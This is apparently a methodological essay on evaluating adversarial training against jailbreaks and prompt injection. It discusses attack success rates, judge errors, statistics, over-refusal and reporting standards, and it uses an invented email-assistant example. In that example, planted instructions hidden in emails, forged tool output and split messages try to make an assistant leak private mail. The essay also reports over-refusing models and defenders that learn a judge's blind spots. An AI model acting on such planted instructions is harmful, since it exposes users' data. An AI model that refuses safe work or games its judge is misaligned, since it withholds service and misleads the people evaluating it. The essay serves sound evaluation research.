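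Adaptive attackers avoid this problem because they look for whatever weaknesses remain. Their results are harder to compare, since they depend on the attacker's skill, budget and motivation. For example, in the human contest, 28.8% of attacks submitted against Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded when there was no defense, and 43.7% succeeded against a defense called Spotlighting. For another defense, PromptGuard, the rate rose from 9.3% to 23.8%.

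These defenses probably did not make the model so much easier to attack. Contestants earned more for shorter attacks, so anyone who found a working attack had a reason to submit many trimmed versions of it, and each success counted. The people who attacked the defended and undefended versions may also have differed in skill and persistence. Like a training curve, success per submission can therefore change even when the defender does not.

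A developer can get most of the benefit of both approaches by running fixed attack sets often and a new attacker at each major release. If the attacker has improved since the last release, the developer also needs to retest the old defender, as they would after adding attacks to a test set.

Fixed attacks can show a large gain while a fresh attacker shows almost none, as happened with MetaSecAlign. The fixed attacks indicate how the model will do against the many people who copy known attacks. The fresh attacker's result is the better guide to how it will do against anyone willing to make a few dozen queries to find a new attack.

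## Scoring, repeated attempts and statistical error

Even when a developer runs the right held-out attacks on both versions of a defender, the reported gain can be wrong, because it also depends on how many attempts each test case gets, how often the judge makes mistakes and chance. A model that refuses everything has an ASR of zero, so the ASR alone can't show whether the defender is still useful.

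### Repeated attempts

If an attack succeeds with probability $p$ each time, independently of earlier attempts, its chance of succeeding at least once in $k$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

Repeated attempts can make an attack with a low success rate likely to succeed at least once. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) gives the example of an attack that works 1% of the time, which has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 attempts.

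With repeated attempts, the ASR over a test set also depends on how $p$ varies between cases. Suppose two sets both have a single-attempt ASR of 10%. In one, every case has $p=0.1$, while in the other, $p=1$ for a tenth of the cases and $p=0$ for the rest. With ten attempts per case, the ASR is 65% on the first set and still 10% on the second.

Most real sets lie between these extremes. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) assumes that $p$ follows a Beta distribution with parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$, which gives

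$$\mathrm{ASR}_k=1-\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)\,\Gamma(\beta+k)}{\Gamma(\beta)\,\Gamma(\alpha+\beta+k)},$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial. The average of $p$ is $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$. It is 10% both for $\alpha=1,\beta=9$ and for $\alpha=0.1,\beta=0.9$, but the ASR at ten attempts is 53% in the first case and 26% in the second, where most cases are either very easy or nearly impossible to break. Researchers use such models to predict the ASR at 1,000 attempts from about 100. The prediction is fragile, because it depends on cases that rarely break, and a small sample can't distinguish those from cases that never do.

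Adversarial training can change how $p$ varies across cases as well as its average. Suppose that before training a tenth of cases always break and the rest never do, and that after training every case breaks on 5% of attempts. The single-attempt ASR falls from 10% to 5%, but the ASR at ten attempts rises from 10% to 40%. Measuring ASR over many attempts can also hide a gain. If training lowers $p$ from 50% to 20% in every case, the ASR at 20 attempts falls only from almost 100% to 99%. A curve of ASR against the number of calls to the defender, which *Fair ASR* (2026) uses to compare attacks, would show both problems.

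Adversarial training can make repeating a request almost useless, because the model nearly always gives the same answer. Akhondzadeh and colleagues sampled 100,000 answers to plain harmful requests from the original Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and got 99,699 different answers. A version hardened with DAT, another adversarial training method, gave only 268 different answers, and one of them accounted for 99.7% of the total.

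Researchers sometimes compare ASRs based on very different numbers of attempts. Huang and colleagues reported an ASR of 89% for their own jailbreak method and 31% for GCG, but Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the first figure came from picking the most promising of 392 answers to each request and the second from a single answer. To measure the effect of repetition alone, Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 requests without a jailbreak to a small Llama 2 model 50 times each, using a setting that makes its answers highly random. The judge counted at least one answer as harmful for 83% of the requests. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier evaluation had reached 88%, although with a different judge.

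Stopping at the first success can also lower the per-attempt success rate. In the set where a tenth of the cases always break, the attacker then makes one attempt on each of those cases and ten on each of the others. For every ten cases, that is one success in 91 attempts, or 1.1%, although the single-attempt ASR is 10%. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) therefore recommends stating the stopping rule and giving both per-attempt and cumulative results. It also warns that near-identical attempts are not independent, so the formula at the start overstates what they add.

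### Errors by the judge

A judge can miss successful attacks and count failed ones as successes. Let $s$ be the share of true successes that it catches and $f$ the share of failures that it wrongly counts. If the true ASR is $p$, the observed ASR will on average be

$$\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{obs}}=s\,p+f\,(1-p).$$

With $s=0.9$ and $f=0.05$, a true fall from 40% to 10% appears as a fall from 39% to 13.5%, so the observed gain is 25.5 points instead of 30. A developer who knows $s$ and $f$ can solve for the true rate:

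$$p=\frac{\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{obs}}-f}{s-f}.$$

False successes matter most when the defender is good. With the same judge, a true ASR of 1% appears as 5.9%, and about 85% of the recorded successes are mistakes. False successes also accumulate over repeated attempts. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, a defender that never gives a harmful answer will still appear to break on 63% of cases after 100 attempts per case.

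The correction works only if the developer measures $s$ and $f$ separately for each version of the defender, because training changes how it answers. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems with the same true ASR of 50% and a judge that is 80% accurate on both. The observed ASRs are 60% and 46% because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems. If they were one model before and after training, the developer would report a 14-point gain where there was none. In practice, two judges often misclassified Claude 2.1's distinctive way of answering safely as harmful, a mistake they rarely made with other models.

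To measure the judge's errors, people need to label a random sample of answers from each version, including answers the judge marked as safe, and read each answer to the end. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) describes a manual check of successful attacks on an Anthropic model. Roughly a fifth of the answers opened with a refusal, a warning or an educational framing but then supplied the harmful content.

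### How unreliable judges are

In *The Missing Compliance Class*, Bin Safi (2026) had eight judge models sort the same answers into refusal, evasion, compliance or gibberish. The answers came from two models, which had each responded to 900 jailbreak prompts. The table shows the share of answers that five of the judges labelled as compliance, and the difference between the two models, calculated from those shares.

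| Judge | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma 3 12B | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.0% | 0.0% | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.1% | 5.7% | 1.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.9% | 14.2% | 2.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 22.0% | 19.9% | 2.1 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 24.8% | 18.2% | 6.6 |

All five judges ranked the models in the same order, but the measured difference between the models is more than six times as large with gpt-oss-20b as the judge as it is with Llama. A measured gain from training would be just as sensitive to the choice of judge.

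The Llama judge labelled none of Gemma's 900 answers as compliant, yet it agreed with Gemini, the reference judge, on 78% of them. Most answers were clear refusals, so a judge could agree with Gemini most of the time without ever recognising a successful attack. Bin Safi recommends printing the number of answers in each category, which would have exposed the problem. The smaller judges tended to label compliant answers as evasion, especially when the harmful content was inside a story. The judge's error rate therefore depends on the attack family as well as the defender, so it can change when the mix of attacks changes.

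The judges that researchers use most look less reliable when checked against human labels. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn and colleagues (2026) collected 6,642 answers that StrongREJECT, a common jailbreak judge, had marked as harmful, and had people rate them. They ran four other judges on a subset with equal numbers of answers that people had rated harmful and harmless. On average, the judges did only slightly better than chance.

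The sample left out everything StrongREJECT had marked as safe, including the plain refusals that are easiest to judge, so this result doesn't mean that those judges are wrong about half of all answers. But the answers in the sample are the kind that would have counted as successes, so errors on them strongly affect the ASR. When Schwinn and colleagues multiplied each attack's ASR by the share of its apparent successes that were real, one ranking reversed. Best-of-N, which makes up to 10,000 attempts at a request, went from the highest ASR to the lowest. This correction removes false successes but can't recover successful attacks that the judge missed.

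Adding more judges has limited benefit because they can make the same mistakes. Schwinn and colleagues found harmful requests on which the judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong. A panel also needs a rule for how many votes make a success, and the choice of rule can change the result of a comparison. Franco attacked three Anthropic models and passed every apparent success to five judges from different companies. The table shows the combined ASR of the two attack methods used on all three models.

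| Votes needed | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 of 5 | 10.39% | 4.45% | 9.91% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| All 5 | 1.37% | 0.82% | 4.11% |

Fable 5 has the lowest ASR under every rule, but Opus 4.8 looks slightly worse than Fable 5.1 under the loosest rule and much better under the stricter ones. Franco had chosen at least four votes as the main rule. The panel saw only answers that an earlier scoring model had flagged, so it could reject false successes but not find successes that the model had missed.

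### Judges that also supply the training reward

The judge that supplies the training reward should not be the only judge in the final test. Training rewards the defender for answers that this judge labels safe, whether or not they are. The defender may learn to be safer, or it may learn a style of harmful answer that the judge misses. In the second case, $s$ falls but $p$ does not. Suppose that the true ASR stays at 40% but training halves $s$ from 0.9 to 0.45, with $f$ still at 0.05. The observed ASR then falls from 39% to 21%, and this apparent 18-point gain comes entirely from the judge missing more harmful answers.

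Measuring $s$ and $f$ before training wouldn't reveal this, because the model may not yet produce the harmful answers that fool the judge. Held-out attacks don't solve the problem either, since the model can answer a new attack in the same style. The test needs human labels or a judge trained differently from the one that supplied the reward, preferably both.

Akhondzadeh and colleagues used StrongREJECT to choose the training attacks, to select which answers to correct and to score the final test. The large fall in ASR they report probably reflects a real improvement, given how often their defender refuses, but its exact size depends on a judge the defender had trained against. The judge also made mistakes in a separate test, in which they asked models for a post promoting payday loans to gambling addicts and made them continue from a compliant opening. One model began writing the post and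 scored 0.43 for harmfulness, below the 0.5 needed for a success. Another wrote that gambling addicts should never take such loans and scored 0.56.

The risk is smaller for the email assistant, where a program can check whether the private mail left the mailbox. But the program may recognise only one way of sending mail, and a defender could then earn a high reward while leaking the data another way.

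### Small changes in the attack

Two tests may use the same attack by name but implement it differently. When Akhondzadeh and colleagues checked their use of GCG, they found that inserting a space between the request and the string that GCG appends to it lowered the ASR on the original Qwen model from 91% to 83% and changed the judge's verdict on 17.3% of individual attacks. GCG optimises the exact sequence of characters, and a space changes how the model divides the text into tokens, so a string that worked before may stop working.

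The final results use the exact strings, without the space. If a developer had tested the original model on these strings and the trained model on the spaced version, the 8-point drop would have looked like a gain in robustness.

Differences between implementations can be much larger. Akhondzadeh and colleagues also reran DAT's published tests with their own implementation of PAIR.

| ASR of PAIR | Original Qwen model | After DAT | Gain, in points |
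|---|---|---|---|
| DAT's developers | 45% | 0% | 45 |
| Akhondzadeh and colleagues | 92% | 35% | 57 |

Both implementations show a large gain, but DAT appears to stop PAIR completely in only one of them. Taking the "before" figure from one row and the "after" figure from the other would give a gain of either 92 or 10 points. The same code therefore has to attack both defenders for the results to be comparable, even when the attack's name and budget match.

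### How precise the measured gain is

Even with a perfect judge and identical attacks, a gain measured on a limited number of cases is partly due to chance. Running the same cases on both versions of the defender reduces this statistical error if the analysis compares the two results for each case. Suppose a test of 200 cases has the following invented results.

| | Broken after training | Resisted after training |
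|---|---|---|
| **Broken before training** | 52 | 28 |
| **Resisted before training** | 8 | 112 |

The ASR falls from 40% to 30%. Only the 36 cases that changed carry information about the gain. If $b$ cases went from broken to resisted, $c$ went the other way and there are $n$ cases in total, then

$$G=\frac{b-c}{n},\qquad \mathrm{SE}(G)=\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}.$$

The gain is 10 points with a standard error of 2.9, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 4 to 16 points. Treating the two runs as if they used unrelated cases gives a standard error of 4.7 and an interval from about 1 to 19 points.

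**Related cases.** This calculation assumes that the cases are independent of one another, but attacks in the same scenario often succeed or fail together. If each scenario contains $m$ attacks and $\rho$ is the correlation between the results of two attacks in the same scenario, the variance of the ASR grows by a factor of

$$1+(m-1)\rho.$$

With 400 attacks in 20 scenarios and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 6.7, so the test is only as precise as one with about 60 independent attacks. A simple remedy is to calculate the gain in each scenario and base the standard error on how much those 20 gains vary. Another is the cluster bootstrap, which repeatedly draws whole scenarios at random and recalculates the gain each time.

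Bin Safi's 900 prompts, for instance, come from only 100 harmful requests, each disguised in nine ways. Requests from one benchmark drew something other than a refusal 15.3 percentage points more often than requests from another. After adjustment for the types of harm in each benchmark, the difference was 11.4 points, and its confidence interval included zero even with 900 answers.

**Training runs.** A claim about a training method also needs several training runs, because the same method can produce better or worse defenders depending on the random seed, which controls details such as the order of the training examples. Suppose five runs produce gains of 12, 20, 5, 17 and 11 points. The mean is 13, with a 95% interval from about 6 to 20. Adding test cases would measure each run's gain more precisely but wouldn't show what gain the next run would produce.

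*The Great Pretender* (2026) cites earlier work by Fraser and colleagues, who found that randomness and trivial changes in procedure caused surprisingly large differences in safety scores after fine-tuning. Akhondzadeh and colleagues trained each model once and note that their results can't show how much the outcome varies between runs. A company needs extra training runs to claim that its method will work again, but not to check whether the model it is about to release has improved.

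### When no attack succeeds

A test in which every attack fails doesn't show that the ASR is zero. If the true ASR is $p$, the chance of seeing no success in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% gives an upper 95% confidence limit of

$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

With no successes in 300 trials, the ASR could still be as high as about 1%. Kaur (2026) similarly calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a test needs 299 trials to rule out a 1% rate with no more than a 5% chance of error. If the 300 trials consist of 30 attempts in each of ten scenarios, and attempts in the same scenario always succeed or fail together, there are only ten independent trials and the upper limit is about 26%.

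Showing an improvement takes far more data when both rates are low. Kaur considers a set of 520 prompts and asks whether the rate of harmful answers is 0.1% or 0.05%. The chance of getting no harmful answers is about 59% at the higher rate and 77% at the lower, so getting none is only weak evidence that the rate has halved. With rates of 1% and 0.5%, getting none is about 14 times as likely at the lower rate.

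A strong attacker can provide the same evidence with far fewer trials. In an invented example from Kaur, an attacker succeeds 90% of the time against vulnerable models and 10% of the time against robust ones. A single failure is then nine times as likely with a robust model as with a vulnerable one, which makes it as informative as about 4,400 clean prompts at the 0.1% rate. But if the attacker succeeds equally often against both kinds of model, its failures provide no information. An attacker with a high ASR against one model is useful for testing only if it does worse against models known to be more robust.

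### Whether the defender is still useful

The easiest way to get an ASR of zero is to refuse everything, and a defender can accidentally train a model to refuse almost everything. Akhondzadeh and colleagues normally include harmless prompts in training so that the model keeps answering them. To test the effect of these prompts, they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for one round with and without them. They evaluated both versions on the attacks, XSTest's 250 safe prompts, and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

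| Model | Harmful requests broken | Safe prompts answered | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 of 100 | 80.0% | 63.8% |
| Trained with harmless prompts | 98 of 100 | 75.6% | 63.9% |
| Trained without harmless prompts | 1 of 100 | 0.0% | 63.0% |

The last model does very well on ASR, but it refused all 250 safe prompts. Its MMLU score barely changed, so a developer who checked usefulness only with a multiple-choice test would have missed the problem.

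Measures of over-refusal also have errors. Akhondzadeh and colleagues found that the original Qwen model answered 84% of the safe prompts, while DAT's developers had reported 75%. Some answers are also hard to classify. For example, one trained model called it inappropriate to end a running Python program and then gave the commands for doing so.

For an agent such as the email assistant, the natural counterpart is task completion. A developer can report the share of attacked runs in which the assistant ignores the planted instruction and also finishes the summary. The developer should also test the assistant on mailboxes that contain no attack, because an assistant that treats every email as a possible attack will fail there too.

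Refusals also complicate comparisons between models, as Franco's study of Anthropic's models shows. The study used 7,826 harmful requests and four families of attack, but compared the models on only the two attacks that ran in full against all three, the tree search TAP and the persuasion method PAP. The models often returned an empty response, which can never count as a success. Across both attacks, Opus 4.8 gave a non-empty response to 91.0% of attempts, Fable 5 to 56.1% and Fable 5.1 to 76.4%. Franco therefore calculated the ASR both over all attempts and over only those that received a non-empty response.

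| Attack and denominator | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP, all attempts | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.75% |
| TAP, answered attempts | 10.1% | 9.7% | 12.1% |
| PAP, all attempts | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| PAP, answered attempts | 3.1% | 0.7% | 9.5% |

TAP succeeded in 8.75% of all attempts against Fable 5.1 and 5.02% against Fable 5, which makes the newer model look about 1.7 times as vulnerable. If we count only the attempts the models answered, the rates are 12.1% and 9.7%, a ratio of about 1.2. Fable 5.1 is far more vulnerable than Fable 5 to PAP by either measure. Franco concludes that Fable 5's advantage against TAP comes largely from declining to respond, but that its advantage against PAP is a real difference in robustness.

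The attack success rate (ASR) over all attempts is the better measure of how often an attacker succeeds, because an empty response to a harmful request is a successful defense. The rate over answered attempts also compares the models on different sets of prompts, since each model's refusals determine which prompts are counted. If Fable 5 declined mainly the attacks that were easiest to resist, its rate on the rest would rise even though it had become no easier to break. Comparing the models only on attempts that both answered would remove part of this problem.

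Franco also used a newer attacker model against Fable 5.1 than against the other two, and acknowledges that this may account for some of the difference in results. Running the newer attacker against Fable 5 would show whether it does. Determining whether Fable 5's silence is appropriate or over-refusal would also require sending it harmless requests.

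## What to report

Readers of a robustness claim usually can't run the sealed attacks or inspect the training log, so they depend on what the developer chooses to report. Researchers working on image classifiers had the same problem and agreed on reporting conventions, some of which still apply to language models.

### Earlier checklists and leaderboards

By 2019, researchers had shown that most published defenses for image classifiers were much weaker than claimed. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) largely blamed poor testing and published a checklist of common mistakes. They ask developers to state a threat model, adapt their attacks to the defense, plot attack success against the attacker's budget, report accuracy on unaltered images, and release the code and the trained model. They also warn against testing only with the attacks used in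 training. Even if a training attack was the strongest known, it probably isn't the strongest against the finished defense, because the developer has tuned the defense against it.

When a test uses several attacks, Carlini and colleagues recommend that developers count a case as broken if any of the attacks breaks it. If two attacks each break 40% of cases with no overlap, an attacker who can try both breaks 80%. Reporting only the best single attack's rate would understate the weakness by half.

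Carlini and colleagues call their checklist "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a complete evaluation, and they ask readers not to follow it mechanically. *Learning to Defend by Learning to Attack* (2018), which proposes a defense trained against a learned attacker, shows why. Its appendix answers every item on the checklist, but readers learn little from some of the answers. Under "threat model", it lists components that the defense lacks, such as a detector, but doesn't state the attacker's goals or capabilities.

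A leaderboard lets someone other than the developer test a model. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) ran the same suite of four attacks, AutoAttack, on more than 120 classifiers. The attacks run in sequence, each on the images that the earlier ones failed to break, and need no tuning for particular models. All classifiers in a ranking face the same limit on changes to an image. The leaderboard also lists the lowest known accuracy for each model, so if someone later finds a stronger attack, the new result appears beside the AutoAttack one. AutoAttack flags results that may be unreliable, and the organisers then try attacks adapted to those models.

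Standard test conditions can be unsuitable. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that the default limit on how much an attack can change an image is so high that even simple detectors catch nearly all the altered images. Few of those attacks would therefore succeed against a system that checked its inputs.

Much of this did not carry over to language models. Croce and colleagues exclude classifiers that give random outputs, because randomness makes standard attacks fail without necessarily making the model more robust. Language models normally sample their answers at random, so a similar rule would exclude most of them. The organisers also need a copy of each model, and companies keep their best models private. Text also has no agreed equivalent of a maximum change per pixel.

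Some sanity checks designed for image attacks don't work for text. An attacker who can change an image without limit should always succeed, so a success rate that levels off below 100% points to a fault in the test. With planted emails, the same result doesn't necessarily indicate a fault, because there may be no email that defeats a given assistant. Carlini and colleagues also treat it as a warning sign when attacks without gradients beat attacks with them, but this is very common for text because gradient search over text is unreliable.

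The "best known" column is worth copying. A company could publish its own ASR for a model, then add the higher figure when outsiders find a stronger attack. This would keep an outdated result from standing uncorrected for years.

### What developers report now

The table compares four accounts of adversarial training: OpenAI's announcement of the hardened Atlas browser agent, the GPT-Red paper, and the papers on Self-RedTeam and AdvGame. It covers the main text of the papers but not the appendices.

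| | Atlas (OpenAI) | GPT-Red (Wallace and colleagues) | Self-RedTeam (Liu and colleagues) | AdvGame (Paulus and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of test attacks | Not stated | GPT-Red, human contestants, an online game | Public benchmarks and three automated methods | Public benchmarks, three automated methods, its own attacker |
| Separation from training | Not stated | Stronger attacks, whole datasets and one domain held out | Training requests and one test share a public source | Training requests and one test share a public source |
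| Attacker's budget | Not stated | Access stated, number of queries not stated | Not stated | Default settings of each method |
| Attempts per case | Not stated | Not stated for most tests | Not stated | Ten for its own attacker, otherwise not stated |
| Judge | Not stated | Not stated for most tests | Safety classifiers, GPT-4o, benchmark labels | GPT-4o and a benchmark's own judge |
| Uncertainty | Not stated | Not stated for GPT-5.6 | Intervals on training curves, not on final results | Not stated |
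| Over-refusal | Not stated | Measured, but no figure | Two sets of harmless requests | Two sets of harmless requests |
| Same attacks on a baseline | Not stated | Earlier models | Original model and one trained on fixed attacks | Original model and Self-RedTeam |

Nobody gives an interval for the final ASR, which is the easiest omission to fix. The Atlas announcement reports no measured gain, although OpenAI had already sent the retrained model to every Atlas user. The blog post could have included a single before-and-after figure, even if a full evaluation was too much to expect.

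A reported attack success rate (ASR) can be ambiguous. For the repeated competition, Wallace and colleagues write in the text that they report ASR relative to the number of attempts, but the caption describes an average across attempts. An ASR below 4% means something different if it is the share of all attempts that succeeded than if it is the share of scenarios in which an attack succeeded within a given number of attempts.

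Missing settings also make it hard to reconcile results from different papers. Liu and colleagues report that Self-RedTeam lowered PAIR's ASR on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from 30.5% to 18.5%, a relative reduction of 39%. Paulus and colleagues tested a version supplied by Self-RedTeam's developers and found that PAIR's ASR fell from 45.0% to 37.2%, a relative reduction of 17%. The discrepancy could come from the number of queries, the judge or the test requests, but the two papers' main texts don't give enough detail to tell which.

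The newest system cards, the safety documents that companies publish with their models, cover some of these points in more detail. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than those of Claude Opus 5 on every prompt-injection evaluation it includes. It also reports that the model rarely refuses harmless requests. However, Anthropic had temporarily set its cyber safeguards to block more than it would like while it worked to reduce false alarms from the classifiers that screen for misuse. Users can therefore run into refusals that aren't counted in the model's own score.

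Anthropic published similar comparisons for Claude Haiku 5.5 in October 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026), the model wrongly refused 0.82% of harmless requests, down from 3.05% for Haiku 4.5. It largely matched Anthropic's bigger models against adaptive attackers in coding and computer use, but did worse than two of them on a separate benchmark from Gray Swan, an AI security company. Reporting only one of those tests would mislead readers about how the models rank.

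OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) covers jailbreaks, multi-turn jailbreaks and prompt injection in separate sections. Cross's *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (2026) gives GPT-6 Sol's robustness as 99.99% against direct injections and 97.13% against indirect ones. The failure rate is therefore nearly 300 times higher when the attack arrives in outside material, a difference that a single average would hide.

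Gray Swan has published independent figures for Google's Gemini 4 models in its Frontier Hazard Tracker. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that attackers compromised Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks, and one of Nvidia's open models 94.3% of the time. If each attack had the same independent chance of success, 2.3% within 15 attacks would mean about 0.16% per attack, so this figure isn't directly comparable to a per-attack rate from a company's own tests. These figures compare finished models and don't show what adversarial training contributed to any of them.

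### A minimum report

Seven items would let a reader check most claims about a robustness gain. A paper should also state the threat model, judge, number of attempts and attacker budget next to each attack success rate (ASR).

| Item | Error it guards against | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Training curve, labelled as a diagnostic | Taking a change in reward for a change in robustness | Almost nothing, since the log exists |
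| Attack mix over time | Population drift and an attacker that narrows | Sorting a sample of training attacks by family |
| ASR before and after on an unchanged held-out set, by family | Changed attacks, and averages that conceal a weak family | Building and guarding the set; running it is cheap |
| A fresh attacker with an equal budget against both models | A defender that only resists its training attacker or old attacks | One full search per model, repeated a few times |
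| A control trained without adversarial attacks | Crediting the attacks with gains from other training | A second training run |
| Usefulness, with and without attacks | A defender that refuses or stops working | Harmless tasks, some of which resemble attacks |
| Several training seeds, with intervals | Luck in one run or in the choice of test cases | Training cost times the number of runs |

Developers should publish the curve because it can reveal a collapsed attacker or a broken judge, but they should not quote it as a result. Even curves measured on validation data can mislead. Paulus and colleagues compared a judge that chooses the better of two answers with one that scores each answer separately. The curves looked better with separate scores, but they call this improvement "misleading" because a different judge had produced each curve. On disguised harmful requests from WildJailbreak,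 the model trained with separate scores had an ASR of 30.8%, compared with 8.5% for the model trained with pairwise comparisons.

A control can show that much of a method's gain does not come from the part its developers care about most. Paulus and colleagues also trained a defender against an attacker that had learned to write in the correct format but not to get better at jailbreaks. The attack success rate on the WildJailbreak requests was 69.6% for the original model, 16.6% after training against this weak attacker and 8.5% after training against one that kept improving. So 53 of the 61 points did not require the attacker to improve. The other 8 points are still worth having, since they halve the remaining successes, but with only the original model for comparison, all 61 would have seemed to come from the improving attacker.

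A further control is a model trained on the same tasks, with the same number of updates and the same harmless examples, but without adversarial attacks. If its attack success rate (ASR) also falls, that part of the gain came from ordinary training.

When a judge model supplies the training reward, training a second defender with a different judge is a useful extra check. Liu and colleagues trained one defender with WildGuard and another with Qwen3Guard, then scored both with WildGuard. On the WildJailbreak requests, the attack success rate was 48.9% for the defender trained with WildGuard and 44.1% for the other. If the gain had come from learning WildGuard's blind spots, the defender trained with Qwen3Guard should have done worse. The two judges may share some blind spots, so this check doesn't replace a sample of human labels.

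Measuring usefulness takes more than one set of harmless requests. After AdvGame training, the Llama model complied with 88.0% of the harmless requests in XSTest, up from 84.4%. On harmless requests from WildJailbreak, which are worded to look like attacks, compliance fell from 98.8% to 69.9%. A developer who used only XSTest could have reported that training made the model more helpful.

The control and the repeated runs take the most computing, but a company can do both on a smaller model and say so in the report. The before-and-after test needs only a saved copy of the old model and a few hours of computing, so a company has no good reason to leave it out.

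### The form filled in

All the numbers below are invented. A developer has hardened the email assistant from the opening example. The attacker can plant text in messages but can't change the user's request, and a program checks whether private mail left the mailbox. The developer trained five hardened assistants and five controls that did the same mail tasks without attacks.

The training log is for diagnosis only. The logged ASR was 55% at the start and 52% at the end, while the share of attacks using text that imitates the assistant's reasoning grew from 20% to 65%.

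The sealed held-out set has 800 attacks, 200 per family, with one fresh attempt each. The gain is the control's attack success rate minus the hardened assistant's, averaged over the five runs.

| Attack family | Used in training | Original | Control | Hardened | Gain over control, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimed authority | Yes | 46% | 44% | 11% | 33 points (28 to 38) |
| Imitated reasoning | Yes | 62% | 60% | 18% | 42 points (36 to 48) |
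| Forged tool output | No | 50% | 47% | 34% | 13 points (7 to 19) |
| Instructions split across messages | No | 42% | 41% | 39% | 2 points (−4 to 8) |
| Mean | | 50% | 48% | 25.5% | 22.5 points (19 to 26) |

A new attacker, unrelated to the one used in training, searched for attacks in 100 mailboxes. It started from the same point against each assistant, and the developer repeated each search three times.

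| Measure | Original | Control | Hardened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mailboxes broken within 10 queries | 58% | 57% | 21% |
| Mailboxes broken within 100 queries | 93% | 92% | 64% |
| Mailboxes broken within 500 queries | 99% | 99% | 91% |
| Summaries finished, no attack present | 94% | 95% | 92% |
| Summaries finished and attack ignored | 46% | 49% | 70% |
| Legitimate requests in emails wrongly ignored | 3% | 3% | 9% |

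The log is nearly flat, and on its own it would suggest that the training failed. The other results support this claim:

> Adversarial training lowered the average attack success rate on four families of planted emails to 25.5%, from 48% with the same training without attacks. Most of the gain was on the two families used in training. The gain was smaller on one unseen family, and there was no clear gain on the other. A new attacker broke far fewer mailboxes with 10 queries, but still broke 91% with 500. The assistant also ignored legitimate requests more often.

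They do not support the following one, which is shorter and would probably end up in the press release:

> Adversarial training nearly halved the assistant's vulnerability to prompt injection.

The average attack success rate nearly halved, but only because the developer gave each attack family equal weight. An attacker who splits his instructions across several messages succeeds about as often as before, and he can use that method every time. An attacker who makes 500 queries also succeeds almost as often as before. Every attack came through email, so the table can't show how the assistant would handle attacks through a new tool.

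Another developer might care mainly about attackers who give up after a few attempts. For that developer, the fall from 57% to 21% is the most important result in the report, and it might well justify having the assistant ignore more legitimate requests.

### Whether to publish the attacks

Readers can't check a report without seeing the attacks, even if it follows the whole form. Publishing the attacks would let readers find held-out attacks that nearly copy training attacks, verdicts by the judge that they dispute, and supposedly harmful requests that a model had no reason to refuse.

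Carlini and colleagues argue convincingly that developers should release the code and the exact model they tested, since a paper rarely describes a defense completely. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, for example, spent five times longer rebuilding the 2018 conference defenses than attacking the rebuilt versions. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) examines 13 later defenses, all of whose developers had published their source code or supplied it on request. The paper also provides code for all its attacks so that others can repeat the tests or apply them to new defenses.

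The risks are greater with language models that people already use. A planted email that works on a commercial assistant can expose someone's private mail, while an altered photograph that fools a research classifier harms almost nobody. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that others could use their attacks against less secure models. Published attacks can also end up in training data, which makes them unreliable as a test.

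A trained attacker is more dangerous to release than a list of its attacks, because it can write new attacks for each new target, while the list goes out of date as companies fix their models. Paulus and colleagues recommend keeping attack prompts, training records and copies of the attacker in controlled settings for authorised testing. But they have published their training code, and their runs took at most 48 hours on 16 high-end processors. Withholding the trained attacker therefore mainly delays a well-equipped group, which could train its own.

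For Atlas, OpenAI has published only one demonstration attack and none of the reasoning traces that its own attacker could read. One reason OpenAI gives for using those traces is the advantage they provide over outside attackers. The GPT-Red paper is more open and prints eight randomly chosen attacks with the responses of an older model and GPT-5.6. Random examples are much better than hand-picked ones for judging what the attacks are like, but eight are too few to confirm a success rate.

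Carlini and colleagues hold defenses to Kerckhoffs' principle, the rule in cryptography that a system should stay secure even when the attacker knows how it works. A defender may still keep some values secret if they are easy to replace and nobody can work them out by querying the system. The same two conditions suit a sealed test. Its method, attack families, judge and number of cases should be public, and the attacks can stay secret as long as someone can write replacements when they leak.

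An outside evaluator can hold the sealed set. Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls what it publishes, which removes the most obvious pressure on its results. In Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*, Gray Swan's senior vice president Nick Winter calls for evidence that people can verify and challenge. The company developed 12 of the tracker's 17 tests with Nvidia, whose models it ranks. An Nvidia model came last on prompt injection, so that result shows no sign of favouritism, but readers should know about the arrangement.

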